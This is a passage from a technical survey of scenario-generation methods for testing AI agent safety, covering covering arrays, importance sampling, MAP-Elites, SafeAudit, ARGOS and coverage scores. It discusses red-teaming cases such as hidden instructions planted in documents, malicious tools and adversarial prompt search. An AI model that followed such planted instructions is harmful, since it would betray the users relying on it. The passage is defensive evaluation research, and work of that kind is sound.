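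Their solution is the *semi-concrete scenario*, which fixes every category but leaves each number as a range. A program selects semi-concrete scenarios that together cover every level or every pair of levels, then draws the numbers at random.

They tested this in simulation on an adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. Their model of possible scenarios has 31 numerical parameters, and experts divided each into three smaller ranges. Those ranges alone would give 3³¹, or about 618 trillion, combinations. The team compared three ways of choosing the numbers:

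| Method | Choice of numbers | Scenarios covering every level | Scenarios covering every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values (the baseline) | One expert-chosen value per small range | 7 | 80 |
| Whole range | Random value from the full range | 5 | 30 |
| Small ranges | Random value from the small range that the scenario specifies | 7 | 80 |

To measure effectiveness, the team created 50 faulty versions of the cruise control and counted how many each set of scenarios exposed. They repeated the random draws ten times.

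When the sets covered only single levels, drawing from the whole range exposed more faults than using fixed values (p = 0.042, a large effect). The advantage of small ranges over fixed values was less certain (p < 0.069, a medium effect). When the sets covered pairs, small ranges clearly did better than fixed values (p < 0.005, a large effect). Drawing from the whole range only matched fixed values, but it needed 30 scenarios instead of 80.

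Birkemeyer and colleagues then had a program redraw the numbers, up to 50 times, if no object entered the car's field of view within ten seconds. This feedback helped the smallest sets (p = 0.03, a large effect) but made little difference to the others (p = 0.4 to 0.9). It required 1.2% more simulation with whole ranges and 14% more with small ones. The feedback removes scenarios in which nothing happens, but it doesn't steer the rest towards a crash.

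The study covers one system and reports ten comparisons, so results with p-values just below 0.05 could be due to chance. The result for small ranges with pairs is better supported.

Both steps transfer easily to agent scenarios. A mistaken payment of €5,000 is trivial for a bank and disastrous for a pensioner, so a developer should choose the amount after deciding the rest of the scenario. In place of the ten-second check, the developer can check whether the agent opened the document that contains the hidden instruction. If it didn't, the developer can change the task and try again.

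### WM-Cov and its coverage score

Some driving simulators now use generative models to invent the traffic or the camera images, which brings them closer to the pipelines that write agent data. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, propose a way to decide when such a simulator has produced enough evidence. They record separately which conditions a tester requested, which ones occurred, and which of those produced valid evidence. Their coverage score combines single levels with pairs:

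coverage = α × (weighted average coverage of each axis) + (1 − α) × (coverage of pairs)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts. The score counts only admissible levels, so an impossible level doesn't lower it. Cui and colleagues calculate pair coverage "analogously" for selected pairs of axes but don't explain how to decide which pairs of levels are admissible. A developer would still need a list of forbidden pairs, because impossible combinations could otherwise keep the score from ever reaching 100%.

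In one experiment, they started with 1,219 dangerous-looking events from a traffic simulator. Only 230 were valid failures of the driving system, and another 299 were valid high-risk events. The other 690 were artefacts, meaning that the simulation itself had caused the apparent danger. (A gap in the map can trigger an emergency stop, for instance.) Cui and colleagues then selected 100 events in several ways:

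| Selection rule | Coverage | Valid failures | Artefacts or invalid events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.6% | 15 | 55 |
| Highest risk | 9.2% | 100 | 0 |
| Highest coverage | 24.3% | 17 | 58 |
| WM-Cov | 22.9% | 99 | 0 |

Selecting for coverage alone barely improved on random selection, and more than half of the selected events were artefacts. WM-Cov also rewards risk and realism and penalises artefacts. Its zero in the last column largely results from that penalty, because the events were already labelled before selection began. The experiment shows how useful good labels are, but not how to get them.

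A second experiment sent 360 requests to a generative simulator, covering two driving systems, two run lengths and six conditions, such as fog at dawn with cyclists. The simulator completed 304 runs and partly completed the other 56. For one driving system, all 15 of the longer runs in ordinary cloudy weather failed for technical reasons. A software fault may likewise leave a cell empty in agent data, even if the combination makes sense.

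### What the score hides when one dangerous cell is missing

Suppose a hospital's dispensing tool wrongly reports that it failed to release a dose of a strong painkiller. The agent repeats the order, and the patient dies. In the example grid, this scenario combines physical harm, corrupted tool feedback, severity 5 and reversibility 5.

The repaired 80-row covering array doesn't include this cell, because its only row with physical harm and corrupted tool feedback has severity 1 and reversibility 1. The array still includes every level and all 281 permitted pairs, so its WM-Cov score is already 100% and adding the fatal scenario wouldn't change it.

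Even a missing pair barely lowers the score. If the data had no scenario with physical harm and severity 5, pair coverage would be 280/281 and, with α = 0.5, the score would be 99.8%. The score would be the same if the missing pair were functional harm with severity 1. The formula weights whole axes but not individual levels, so a developer can't make severity 5 count for more.

Cui and colleagues recommend ending testing when coverage has almost stopped growing, few new types of failure appear and the estimated failure rate is precise enough. In one test, a simplified version of this rule stopped after 66 runs. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs has a 94% chance of not appearing in 66. The full rule also forbids stopping while any required combination is missing, but this only helps with combinations that someone has listed as required.

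### Importance sampling

In *importance sampling*, a tester draws dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road and gives each result a weight to correct for this. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, give the standard estimator for the probability of a failure:

P̂ = (1/N) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here N is the number of runs, and I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. The probability of situation x is p(x) in ordinary traffic and q(x) under the tester's distribution, called the *proposal*. Unlike stratified sampling, which fixes the number of runs in each group, importance sampling changes the probability of each draw.

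Suppose one situation in 1,000 is a tight cut-in, where a car moves into the lane just ahead of a truck. The truck crashes in 20% of tight cut-ins and never otherwise, so the true crash rate is 0.02%. A tester who runs 1,000 random simulations has an 82% chance of seeing no crash.

Now suppose the proposal makes half of the situations tight cut-ins. The tester can expect about 500 of them and 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

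100 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0002, or 0.02%

with a standard error of about 9% of that value. Random sampling would need about 555,000 runs to be as precise.

The method fails if the proposal leaves out a dangerous region. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is a broken-down lorry without lights, and the truck always hits it. The true crash rate is now 0.03%. If the proposal never includes the lorry, the tester still gets an estimate of about 0.02%, with the same small standard error, and can't tell from the results that a third of the crashes are missing.

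A proposal that rarely includes the lorry is hardly better than one that never does. If it includes the lorry once in a million draws, 1,000 runs will almost certainly miss it. If the lorry does appear, its weight is 0.0001 ÷ 0.000001 = 100, and that single crash raises the estimate to about 10%. The estimator is right on average, but any one estimate is either far too low or far too high.

Gao and Karniadakis reduce this risk by adding a distribution that makes extreme situations more likely to be sampled, and phasing it out as the search progresses. A simpler safeguard is to draw 10% of the runs from ordinary traffic, which keeps every weight at or below 10. This prevents the absurd estimates, but 1,000 runs would still have only about a 1% chance of including the lorry.

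Training data doesn't need these weights, but a narrow proposal is still a danger. A language model that writes scenarios without guidance is in effect a proposal distribution, and if it almost never writes about a certain combination, weighting the scenarios afterwards can't add that combination to the data.

### Learning where the failures are

A tester who doesn't know which conditions cause crashes can build a proposal from test results. Warner and colleagues tried two ways of doing this with their truck. In each simulation, another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck, and the method distorted the truck's perception of where that vehicle was.

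*Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that chooses the distortions. The penalty for a run without a collision grows with the smallest distance between the vehicles. *Diffusion-based failure sampling* repeatedly trains a generative model on the 30% of distortions that brought the vehicles closest together. Both methods can therefore learn from near misses before finding any crashes.

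Warner and colleagues trained each method for 1,000 runs, then tested the methods on 300 more. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of the test runs, and diffusion-based sampling in 3.1%. The higher rate isn't necessarily better, because adaptive stress testing was prone to *mode collapse*, where a method keeps producing the same kind of failure, and its distortions were much less likely under the assumed sensor noise. The diffusion model's collisions were more varied and more likely. Of nine, five resulted from mistakes by the truck's planner, and four were unavoidable because the truck could not have braked hard enough.

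The better method depends on the tester's goal. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. A developer of safety data usually wants many different failures instead, but almost 300 versions of the same crash could all belong to one cell.

### MAP-Elites: keeping the best result in every cell

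MAP-Elites preserves variety by letting candidates compete only with others in the same cell. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Robots that can adapt like animals* to prepare a six-legged robot for injuries. They wanted a large collection of different ways to walk, so that the robot could switch to one that hardly used a broken leg.

Their grid had six axes, one for the share of time each leg spends on the ground. Each axis had five levels, which makes 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The search worked as follows:

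1. Generate 400 random gaits, simulate them, and record each gait's cell and walking speed.
2. Keep only the fastest gait in each cell.
3. Pick a filled cell at random, copy its gait and change the copy slightly.
4. Simulate the new gait. Store it if its cell is empty or if it is faster than the gait already there.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

After 40 million simulated trials, which took about two weeks, the archive contained roughly 13,000 gaits. Using this archive, the damaged robot typically found a workable way to walk in about a minute.

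Filled cells help the search reach empty ones because a small change to a good solution often produces a good solution of another type. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, found that most of the best solutions came from parents in nearby cells, but the solutions' full ancestries often crossed large parts of the grid. In a test with small neural networks, MAP-Elites filled more cells than random sampling or two other search methods, although Mouret and Clune describe their data as preliminary.

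The same approach could lead a developer to the fatal painkiller dose from the payroll scenario, in which a tool wrongly reports a failure and the agent pays everyone twice. Replacing the payroll tool with a dispensing tool changes the harm from financial to physical and makes it permanent, but the agent's mistake stays the same. A writer who started with only the four labels might never think of the painkiller scenario. LORIA's *Quality Diversity Algorithms* mentions that MAP-Elites has already been used on text, in a search for adversarial prompts during the development of Meta's Llama 3.

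MAP-Elites is less necessary for a risk grid than for robot design, however. Mouret and Clune point out that it is unnecessary if one can go directly to any chosen cell. A robot designer can't do this with gaits, but a developer can ask a language model for a scenario with four given labels. The archive is still useful when the model fails to produce the requested scenario or produces one that belongs in another cell, because it stores each scenario according to its content rather than the developer's request.

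The number of cells in a MAP-Elites grid still grows exponentially, which Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) call the method's main drawback in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*. MAP-Elites also can't add a level that the developer left out. When a cell stays empty, the search doesn't show whether the combination is impossible or just hard to find.

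### Text has no physics and no distance to a crash

Driving simulators reject many incoherent scenarios automatically. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a method that generates difficult scenarios for retraining driving models, accepts a scenario only if it runs without errors, is physically possible and follows traffic rules. Language models that write agent safety scenarios have no comparable check, so they can produce incoherent ones, such as a rescheduled staff meeting that paralyses an ambulance service. If another language model invents the tool results, such a scenario will still run to the end without errors.

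Even simulators produce some nonsensical results. Mouret and Clune found that a quirk in their simulator favoured robots shaped like thin vertical sheets, and most of the dangerous events in Cui and colleagues' first experiment were artefacts. The risk is greater with text. If an archive keeps the scenario that most often makes an agent fail, a confusing or absurd scenario can replace a coherent one. A developer should therefore check coherence first and compare scores only among the scenarios that pass.

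Such checks can also exclude real dangers. Do and colleagues require the other vehicles to keep to their lanes and obey signals, so that any crash is the fault of the system under test. Applied strictly, this requirement rules out drivers who run red lights, even though a self-driving car has to cope with them. This is a normative reason for excluding a scenario, and such reasons don't belong in a risk grid.

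Agent scenarios also lack an equivalent of distance or time to collision. Counting the steps an agent completed towards the harm can be misleading. An agent that reads private mail and opens web pages has completed two of the three steps of the mail theft described earlier, but it may just be doing its job. A harmful action that a safeguard blocked is a clearer near miss, but it appears only after the agent has attempted the action.

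Without a fine-grained score, a search needs many more trials, which are expensive. Cully and colleagues used about 3,000 simulated trials for each cell they filled. At that rate, the 2,000 cells of the example grid would take about 6 million agent runs. Language models can make more purposeful changes than random mutation, so the real number should be much lower, but nobody has measured it on such a grid.

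*SPHINX*, by Do and colleagues, uses a diagnosis of why the driving model fails instead of a numerical score. Two crashes can look identical in the results but have different causes, such as noticing a car too late or steering indecisively. A vision-language model diagnoses the weakness from the driving model's attention and certainty, and the system generates new scenarios that target it. Retraining four driving models with these scenarios raised their average success rate on difficult scenes from 30% to 90%, compared with 50% and 65% for two earlier methods. The test set included scenarios from all three methods, so part of the gain may come from similarity between SPHINX's training and test scenes.

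Agents' failures may be easier to diagnose because their trajectories are already in words. In the payroll case, a developer might find that the agent repeats an action without checking whether the first attempt worked. The developer could then request scenarios that test for this weakness under every harm type, including physical harm. This would produce the painkiller scenario, but would not reveal a danger that has nothing in common with any failure seen so far.

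## SafeAudit and ARGOS: building scenarios from available tools and objects

The story in which a false storm warning leads to unanswered emergency calls is far-fetched because its writer started with labels and had to invent events to connect them. A developer can instead pick an agent, look at what its tools can do, write down what could go wrong, and only then assign a harm type, a risk source and the other levels. If the developer respects the limits of the tools, no scenario falls in a causally impossible cell.

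There is some evidence that ordinary tasks are a good place to look for safety failures. In the 12 safety cases of *LiveClawBench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, agents rejected suspicious-looking attacks more reliably than they handled risks inside normal workflows.

### From tool chains to test cases

*Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to search for gaps in existing benchmarks. Its system, SafeAudit, has a language model write test cases in two phases.

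In the first phase, the model reads the descriptions of an environment's tools and lists sequences of calls that a real user might trigger. For each sequence, it identifies a point of failure, where one step returns something ambiguous, outdated or deceptive and a later step uses it as if it were reliable. The main experiment used 25 such patterns per environment.

The second phase turns each pattern into 20 concrete cases, for a total of 500 per environment, by varying who the user is and how they delegate. A payment pattern might become a request from a start-up's finance chief running payroll, or from a charity treasurer paying out grants. The user might be in a hurry, or might have told the agent not to check back.

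Several measures keep the cases feasible. The prompt lists the tools with their parameters, gives five or six example tasks, and requires the data to contain whatever the task needs. If the user wants to email Alice, the contact list must include an Alice with a valid address. A program discards any case it can't parse.

These measures prevent missing tools and data, but the stories can still be contrived, and the team reports no human ratings of realism. The second prompt also tells the model to imply that someone has already verified the details, which pressures the agent to skip its own check. Some people do write to assistants this way, but a dataset in which nearly every user did would be unrealistic.

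### Rule-resistance, worked through on one case

A new test case may repeat a danger that a benchmark already covers, and comparing their wording is a poor way to tell. SafeAudit instead gives the agent safety rules derived from the benchmark's own cases. If the agent still fails the new case, SafeAudit counts that case as *rule-resistant*, meaning that the benchmark doesn't cover it.

A language model first writes a rule beginning with "MUST" or "MUST NOT" for each benchmark case. A program then repeatedly picks the rule that makes the agent safe on the most remaining cases, and a person removes duplicates. This leaves 7 to 20 rules per environment.

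Now take an example that the team gives its generator. A user writes, "Forward the Q3 Financials to the billing head." The contact search returns an external contractor with billing authority and the company's own billing head. The agent picks the first match, the contractor, and sends confidential accounts outside the company. Suppose the benchmark has produced three rules (these are invented):

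| Rule added to the agent's instructions | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MUST NOT open links from unknown senders | Sends the accounts, since no link is involved | Still unsafe |
| MUST confirm before emailing anyone outside the contact list | Sends the accounts, since the contractor is on the list | Still unsafe |
| MUST NOT email passwords or identity numbers | Sends the accounts, which contain neither | Uncovered |

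The *uncovered rate* is the share of all generated cases that are still unsafe at the end.

The result depends heavily on how the model words the rules. Suppose the benchmark also has a case in which an agent emails the wrong one of two people called Anna. If the model turns this into "MUST ask when a contact search returns several matches", the agent also asks about the billing head, so the billing case is covered. The billing case stays uncovered if the model instead writes "MUST check the surname before emailing a colleague".

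The published algorithm adds each rule to the original instructions on its own, so a case that needs two rules together counts as uncovered. But every extra rule gives the agent another chance to behave safely by luck. If an agent fails a case 90% of the time whatever the rule, it has a 48% chance of failing under all of 7 rules but only a 28% chance under all of 12, so rates from environments with different numbers of rules aren't strictly comparable.

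### SafeAudit against two simpler generators

Chen, Yan and colleagues tested four environments from each of three benchmarks: Agent-SafetyBench (everyday tasks), AgentHarm (harmful requests) and ToolSafety (misuse of outside services). The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, all released in 2024.

One baseline, direct prompting, asks a model to list failures for an agent with the given tools. The other adapts a method by Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *SIRAJ*, that starts from broad risk categories such as data leaks, property loss and physical harm. (The SafeAudit paper gives the number of categories as eight in the main text, but its appendix lists seven, with eight outcomes for each.) All three methods had a budget of 500 cases per environment. The table averages the published uncovered rates over four environments and three models:

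| Benchmark | Direct prompting | SIRAJ | SafeAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 17% | 28% | 46% |
| AgentHarm | 5% | 10% | 13% |
| ToolSafety | 18% | 28% | 35% |

SafeAudit had a higher rate than direct prompting in all 36 comparisons and a higher rate than SIRAJ in 31. The margin between SafeAudit and SIRAJ varied widely. In the health environment with GPT-4o mini, SafeAudit led, 69.6% to 21.8%. With Llama on ToolSafety's utilities, SIRAJ led, 50.0% to 34.6%.

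Part of SafeAudit's lead may come from one line in its prompt, which instructs the model to discard patterns that simple rules could easily block. That is close to asking for a high score on the measure, and the prompt for direct generation lacks this line. Giving every method the same instruction would show how much the tool chains themselves contribute, but the team doesn't report such a test.

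The SIRAJ baseline is also weaker than the original because it generates each case from its outcome alone. In the original, Zhou and colleagues show the model its earlier cases for the same outcome and ask for one with different tool calls or a different attack in the environment. This step increased variety the most. With it, thirty cases per agent and risk category contained an average of 28.4 distinct tool sequences, compared with 18.3 when the model wrote each case independently.

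Some of the SIRAJ sets may also have been much smaller than 500. Any rate measured on 500 cases must be a multiple of 0.2 percentage points. All of SafeAudit's rates are, but three of SIRAJ's rates with GPT-4o mini (9.5%, 11.9% and 42.9%) are not. Those three would fit a set of 42 cases, although other sizes are possible.

### How far to trust the 20% headline

The paper's headline claim, that SafeAudit uncovers more than 20% residual unsafe behaviour that existing benchmarks miss, held in 19 of the 36 comparisons and in none of those on AgentHarm.

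The "existing benchmark" for ToolSafety is only a small sample of that dataset. The team found 6,234 usable conversations and kept 50 for each environment, so each environment's rules reflect 50 cases. A case those rules don't handle might be well covered by the roughly 6,000 conversations left out.

A language model also decides what counts as unsafe. The main judge, a small model trained for the purpose, is 91.5% accurate. When the team replaced it with GPT-4.1 in four environments, SafeAudit still beat direct prompting, but by less:

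| Environment | Lead with the main judge | Lead with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 24.6 points | 12.2 points |
| Bank | 17.2 points | 16.2 points |
| Travel | 23.2 points | 21.4 points |
| Home assistant | 30.6 points | 13.6 points |

The target models matter even more. On five Agent-SafetyBench environments, the uncovered rate was 28–46% for Qwen3-32B but only 7–13% for GPT-5, a 2025 model that is itself no longer current. But a low rate can be hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B had much lower rates than GPT-4o mini on the same benchmark, but that probably doesn't mean it is safer. It completed only 56–72% of harmless tasks, against 84–92% for GPT-4o mini, and an agent that can't finish a chain of tool calls may never reach the harmful step.

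The team checked that its rules don't just make agents refuse everything. Success on harmless tasks fell by about five percentage points on average, or roughly one of the 25 tasks in each environment. Changing the number of patterns from 20 to 35 also made little difference.

Reordering the rules had a larger effect, with standard deviations of 5 to 9 points. The order shouldn't matter, because a case leaves the pool as soon as any one rule makes it safe. The variation presumably comes from the agent or the judge behaving differently from run to run. It is large enough to cast doubt on the narrower wins, such as 51.8% against SIRAJ's 46.4% for travel with GPT-4o mini.

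To test the effect of budget, the team evaluated the first 10, 20 and so on up to 100 cases from a pool of 1,000 in each of two environments. The uncovered rate rose and then levelled off, which they interpret as progress towards broader coverage. This is weak evidence that a larger budget finds more dangers, because the rate is a proportion and would be 100% even if a generator wrote the same rule-resistant story 100 times. Stronger evidence would require a count of distinct patterns.

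### ARGOS: hazards from the properties of objects

Home robots pose the same problem with physical objects in place of tools. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) starts with a short scene, such as a robot delivering hot soup while a child plays nearby. A parser picks out the people, objects and tasks, and the system looks up each one in a list of properties written by experts. The entry for a child, for example, gives a height of 80–120 cm and the ability to accelerate sideways at more than 2 m/s² within 0.3 seconds.

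A language model must then explain how one, two or three of these factors could cause an accident. In the soup scene, the child darts sideways, the robot makes an emergency stop, and the soup spills and scalds the child. A model that checked only for collisions would miss this danger, because the emergency stop itself causes it.

Starting from a scene keeps the number of combinations small. The paper prints 22 entries from the list, and choosing three at a time would give 1,540 combinations, including incoherent ones such as a person who is both a toddler and elderly. A scene with three factors has only seven combinations of one, two or three of them. The team expanded 48 scenes into 365 hazards, an average of between seven and eight per scene.

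The prompt also includes two useful coherence checks. The model may use only things that the scene mentions or the task strictly requires, and when a scenario combines two factors, removing either one must make the accident impossible. The second check requires an interaction order of at least 2, which rules out stories where the accident doesn't depend on one of the labels. The widower's photo album scenario would have failed this check because the notifications could have kept him awake without any wasteful calls.

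Three reviewers with a background in safety-critical systems scored 108 of the scenarios from 1 to 10 without knowing which method had produced them. The model Gemini 3 Pro scored the full set. These are the averages for *long-tail risk*, meaning how far a scenario reveals rare or hidden hazards:

| Method | Gemini, scenarios by DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini, scenarios by GPT-4o | Gemini, the 108 scenarios | Reviewers, the 108 scenarios |
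|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 6.73 | 6.51 | 6.24 | 6.43 |
| Step-by-step prompting | 6.57 | 5.35 | 6.66 | 5.29 |
| ARGOS | 8.21 | 7.90 | 8.56 | 7.26 |

ARGOS ranked first every time, but its lead over plain prompting on the shared sample was 2.3 points in Gemini's ratings and 0.8 in the reviewers'. If each method supplied 36 of the 108 scenarios, the 0.8-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors and could be due to chance. The lead over step-by-step prompting is clearer. Reviewers disliked that method's repetitiveness, and its output for one hot-water scene listed the risk of slipping six times.

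The scoring instructions also favour ARGOS, because they reserve the top marks for features such as several interacting factors or the limits of a robot's sensors, and the ARGOS prompt requires interacting factors. Nobody measured how rare the hazards are in real homes.

The score most relevant to coherence is physical reliability, which covers realistic physics and staying within the scene. The reviewers gave ARGOS 7.94, step-by-step prompting 7.34 and plain prompting 6.97, a modest gain for ARGOS. Neither baseline drew labels at random, so the results don't show how ARGOS would compare with that method.

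ARGOS still depends on a list of object properties supplied by experts. In another scene, a robot handles a rose near a balloon. A plain model limited the robot's speed, although a thorn can burst a balloon at any speed. ARGOS retrieved the property "thorn" and limited the force instead. If the experts had described the rose only as a flower, ARGOS might have made the same mistake.

### Familiar cells fill up first

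Scenarios that fit their setting tend to be the ones people expect there. In *MirrorGuard*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) started from particular applications, generated risky tasks for agents that operate a computer, and then sorted the tasks into eight risk classes. Hate speech and harassment appeared mostly in social and communication apps, and threats to system stability mostly in system tools and programming environments.

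Zhang and colleagues take this as confirmation that their method reflects realistic threats. It may well, but a generator that relied only on stereotypes would produce the same pattern. Their chart can't show whether harassment through a code repository is rare in the results because it seldom happens or because the model failed to generate it.

Starting from available tools and objects can also leave out whole regions of the grid. SafeAudit looks for harm that tools in the environment can cause without a malicious user. Unless someone adds a doctored tool, its scenarios are unlikely to include a malicious tool or a tampered tool description. Those two risk sources account for 20 of the 80 pairs of harm type and risk source in the example grid. Similarly, the infusion pump case can't appear unless someone chooses an environment with a pump.

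A developer who starts from tools can end up with 500 believable scenarios and no indication of what is missing, because there is no grid to show which cells are empty.

### Using a grid as a check afterwards

A developer can recover that list by labelling the finished scenarios. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, describe how to measure the combinations in any set of tests, whether or not anyone built it for coverage. Suppose 500 scenarios for a clinic's email agent turn out as follows (the counts are invented):

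| | Agent's own failure | Indirect prompt injection | Malicious tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Privacy** | 210 | 90 | 0 |
| **Financial** | 130 | 70 | 0 |
| **Physical and health** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the nine pairs are empty, but all five are coherent. The agent could send a patient someone else's dosage instructions. A hidden instruction in an email could make the agent cancel an oxygen delivery. A malicious mail tool could copy messages to a stranger, alter the account number on an invoice or change a dose in an outgoing letter.

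The joint coverage of pairs is therefore 4 ÷ 9, or 44%. The developer still has to decide which pairs are valid, but only among the empty ones, because each of the others already has a believable scenario.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) describes a way to measure the share of combinations in one dataset that are missing from another. It doesn't require a list of valid combinations. If a log of real incidents contains 20 pairs of levels and 6 of them never occur in the scenarios, the value is 30%, and scenarios containing those 6 pairs are the obvious ones to write next.

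Scenarios labelled after they are built don't need a filter for label consistency, because no label was specified in advance. People can still disagree about which labels apply. The billing-head case could be classed as the agent's own failure or as unreliable information from the contact search, and its harm could be classed as harm to privacy or to finances.

SafeAudit already includes a small grid of this kind. A model sorts the uncovered cases by five mechanisms, such as ambiguity or outdated information, and four stages at which the agent can go wrong, to find out which cases are new. It also gives each case a free-form label for what separates the right action from the wrong one. A case is new if no benchmark case has the same mechanism and stage, or if none has an equivalent label. In most environments, more than half of the uncovered cases were new. (The introduction gives a figure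 of about 11%, perhaps as a share of all generated cases.) SafeAudit uses the grid only to compare cases with the benchmark, but could also have listed which of the 20 combinations neither the benchmark nor its own cases had filled.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) made that kind of check on a whole field in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, sorting 40 benchmarks by ten risk categories and six features of method. None focused mainly on robustness. Risks from several agents working together had nine benchmarks, more than any other category, but all nine used sandboxes and restricted tools. Counting by category alone would have made this look like the best-covered risk, even though no benchmark tested it in a realistic environment.

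Scenario sets with no grid can also be checked statistically. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies Good–Turing estimation, which uses the number of kinds of case seen exactly once to estimate the total probability of kinds not yet seen. If 15 of 500 scenarios are the only example of their kind, the next scenario has about a 15 ÷ 500 = 3% chance of being a new kind. This helps a developer decide when to stop running a generator. But the estimate applies only to that generator, so it could be close to zero for the clinic's agent even if no scenario covered malicious tools.

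To fill the empty pairs, the developer has to start from labels again, which risks producing contrived stories. But the request can now include the agent's actual tools, and it covers five pairs instead of the whole grid.

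## The methods compared on one grid of 2,000 cells

A developer who starts with an empty grid has to choose a method for filling it. No published study appears to have run all the methods on the same grid, so the figures below compare them on the example grid. These figures are calculations rather than experimental results, and they assume that every cell is equally likely and every scenario matches its labels. Real generators produce some cells more often than others, so random drawing would do worse in practice.

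### Three planted dangers

Suppose an agent sometimes believes false tool results, and the developer doesn't know when. If the weakness is a *two-level danger*, the agent fails whenever corrupted tool feedback could cause physical harm. If it is a *three-level danger*, the agent fails only when that harm would also be catastrophic (severity 5). If it is a *four-level danger*, the harm must also be permanent (reversibility 5), as with the fatal painkiller dose.

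Some failures do require four conditions at once. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes one from medical device recalls. It appeared only when a patient had received a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, the pump's time was unchanged and the battery was charged.

The table gives the chance that a finished set of 80 scenarios contains each danger:

| How the developer chooses the 80 scenarios | Two-level danger | Three-level danger | Four-level danger |
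|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the whole grid | 63% | 18% | 3.9% |
| 80-row pairwise array | 100% | 20% | 4% |
| Eight random draws per harm type | 66% | 18% | 3.9% |
| One random draw per pair of harm type and risk source | 100% | 20% | 4% |
| Half of the random draws reserved for severity 5 | 63% | 40% | 9.5% |
| One scenario reserved for the four-level cell itself | 100% | 100% | 100% |
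| Random draws, with a filter that accepts 5% of drafts showing the danger and 52% overall | 9% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Any method, after a reviewer wrongly forbids physical harm with corrupted tool feedback | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The array's percentages assume that the developer numbers the levels in random order before applying the formulas, because a fixed array either contains a given danger or doesn't. With random numbering, every triple has a 20% chance of being included and every cell has a 4% chance.

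Random draws are most likely to miss a given pair of harm type and risk source, because those two axes are the longest. Eighty random draws have an 80% chance of including a given pair of harm type and severity, and a 96% chance of including a given pair of severity and reversibility. The array's advantage over random draws therefore ranges from large to small depending on the pair, and it has almost no advantage for a danger that requires a specific combination of four levels.

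How much this matters depends on how many levels must combine to produce a real danger. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) reports that pairwise tests can detect about half of software faults and six-way tests over 99%. But in *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020), which tested control software for trains, pairwise tests exposed 52% of the planted faults on average, three-way tests 57% and four-way tests 60%. Going from two levels to four added only eight points, so many of the missed faults may have depended on something the tests didn't vary. The paper suggests accounting for timing and system state. An agent's failure could likewise depend on the length of the conversation, which isn't an axis of the example grid.

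### Why the array does worse than chance on triples

The 80-row array contains fewer of the 1,250 triples than 80 random draws do (250 against about 280). Each row contains four triples, so 80 rows contain 320, counting repeats. The array has 70 repeats, and the random draws have about 40.

The repeats come from the formulas, which use only the remainder after dividing by five. Malicious user instructions are number 0 on the list of risk sources and malicious tools are number 5, so both get the same severity and reversibility for any given harm type. For instance, psychological harm from either source has severity 5 and reversibility 5. Harm types five places apart on their list have the same problem.

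The developer can avoid the repeats by raising reversibility one level for the last five harm types and one level for the last three risk sources, with 5 going back to 1. Rows that meet both conditions go up two levels. The 80 rows still contain every pair, but no triple occurs twice, so they now include 320 triples (25.6%), which is the maximum for 80 rows and more than random drawing gives.

The change doesn't help with the planted three-level danger, because each pair of harm type and risk source still has only one row, and so only one of the five severities. It does improve coverage of triples that include both severity and reversibility. The new array contains 32% of those with a harm type and 40% of those with a risk source, compared with 27% and 33% for random draws.

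Software testers have found a similar problem with larger combinations. In *Random vs. Combinatorial Methods for Discrete Event Simulation*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei report that the 28-test pairwise array from their network experiment contained slightly more triples than random sets of the same size (75.8% against 73.5%) but fewer four-way combinations (42.9% against 49.9%) and five-way ones (21.7% against 30.6%). They suggest putting random values in the entries that pair coverage leaves free. The example array has free entries too, because each harm type has eight rows but needs only five to be paired with every severity.

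### What pruning, filtering and strata change

Correct pruning improves these odds only a little. Deleting the 80 cells that combine severity 5 with reversibility 1 raises the chance of drawing the four-level danger from 3.9% to 4.1%. Even correctly deleting half the grid would raise it only to 7.7%. If reviewers mistakenly delete the cell that contains the danger, the chance falls to zero, however many scenarios the developer generates.

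Pruning matters more when most of the grid is incoherent. *Formal analysis of the probability of interaction fault detection using random testing* (2012) proves that random tests have a guaranteed minimum chance of finding faults, however many factors interact to cause them, but can do arbitrarily worse than covering arrays when some combinations are impossible. If only 100 of the 2,000 cells made sense, 80 random draws would produce four usable scenarios on average. A covering array built with rules that exclude impossible combinations would have no impossible rows.

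A filter can greatly increase the number of attempts needed to fill a cell, though it doesn't reduce the chance of filling it to zero. If the filter accepts a share q of the drafts for a cell, the developer needs 2,000/q random attempts on average to get one accepted scenario in that cell. At the 52% acceptance rate that *AgentDoG* reports overall, the average is about 3,850 attempts. For a cell with a 5% acceptance rate, the average is 40,000, and a 95% chance of getting at least one accepted scenario takes about 120,000.

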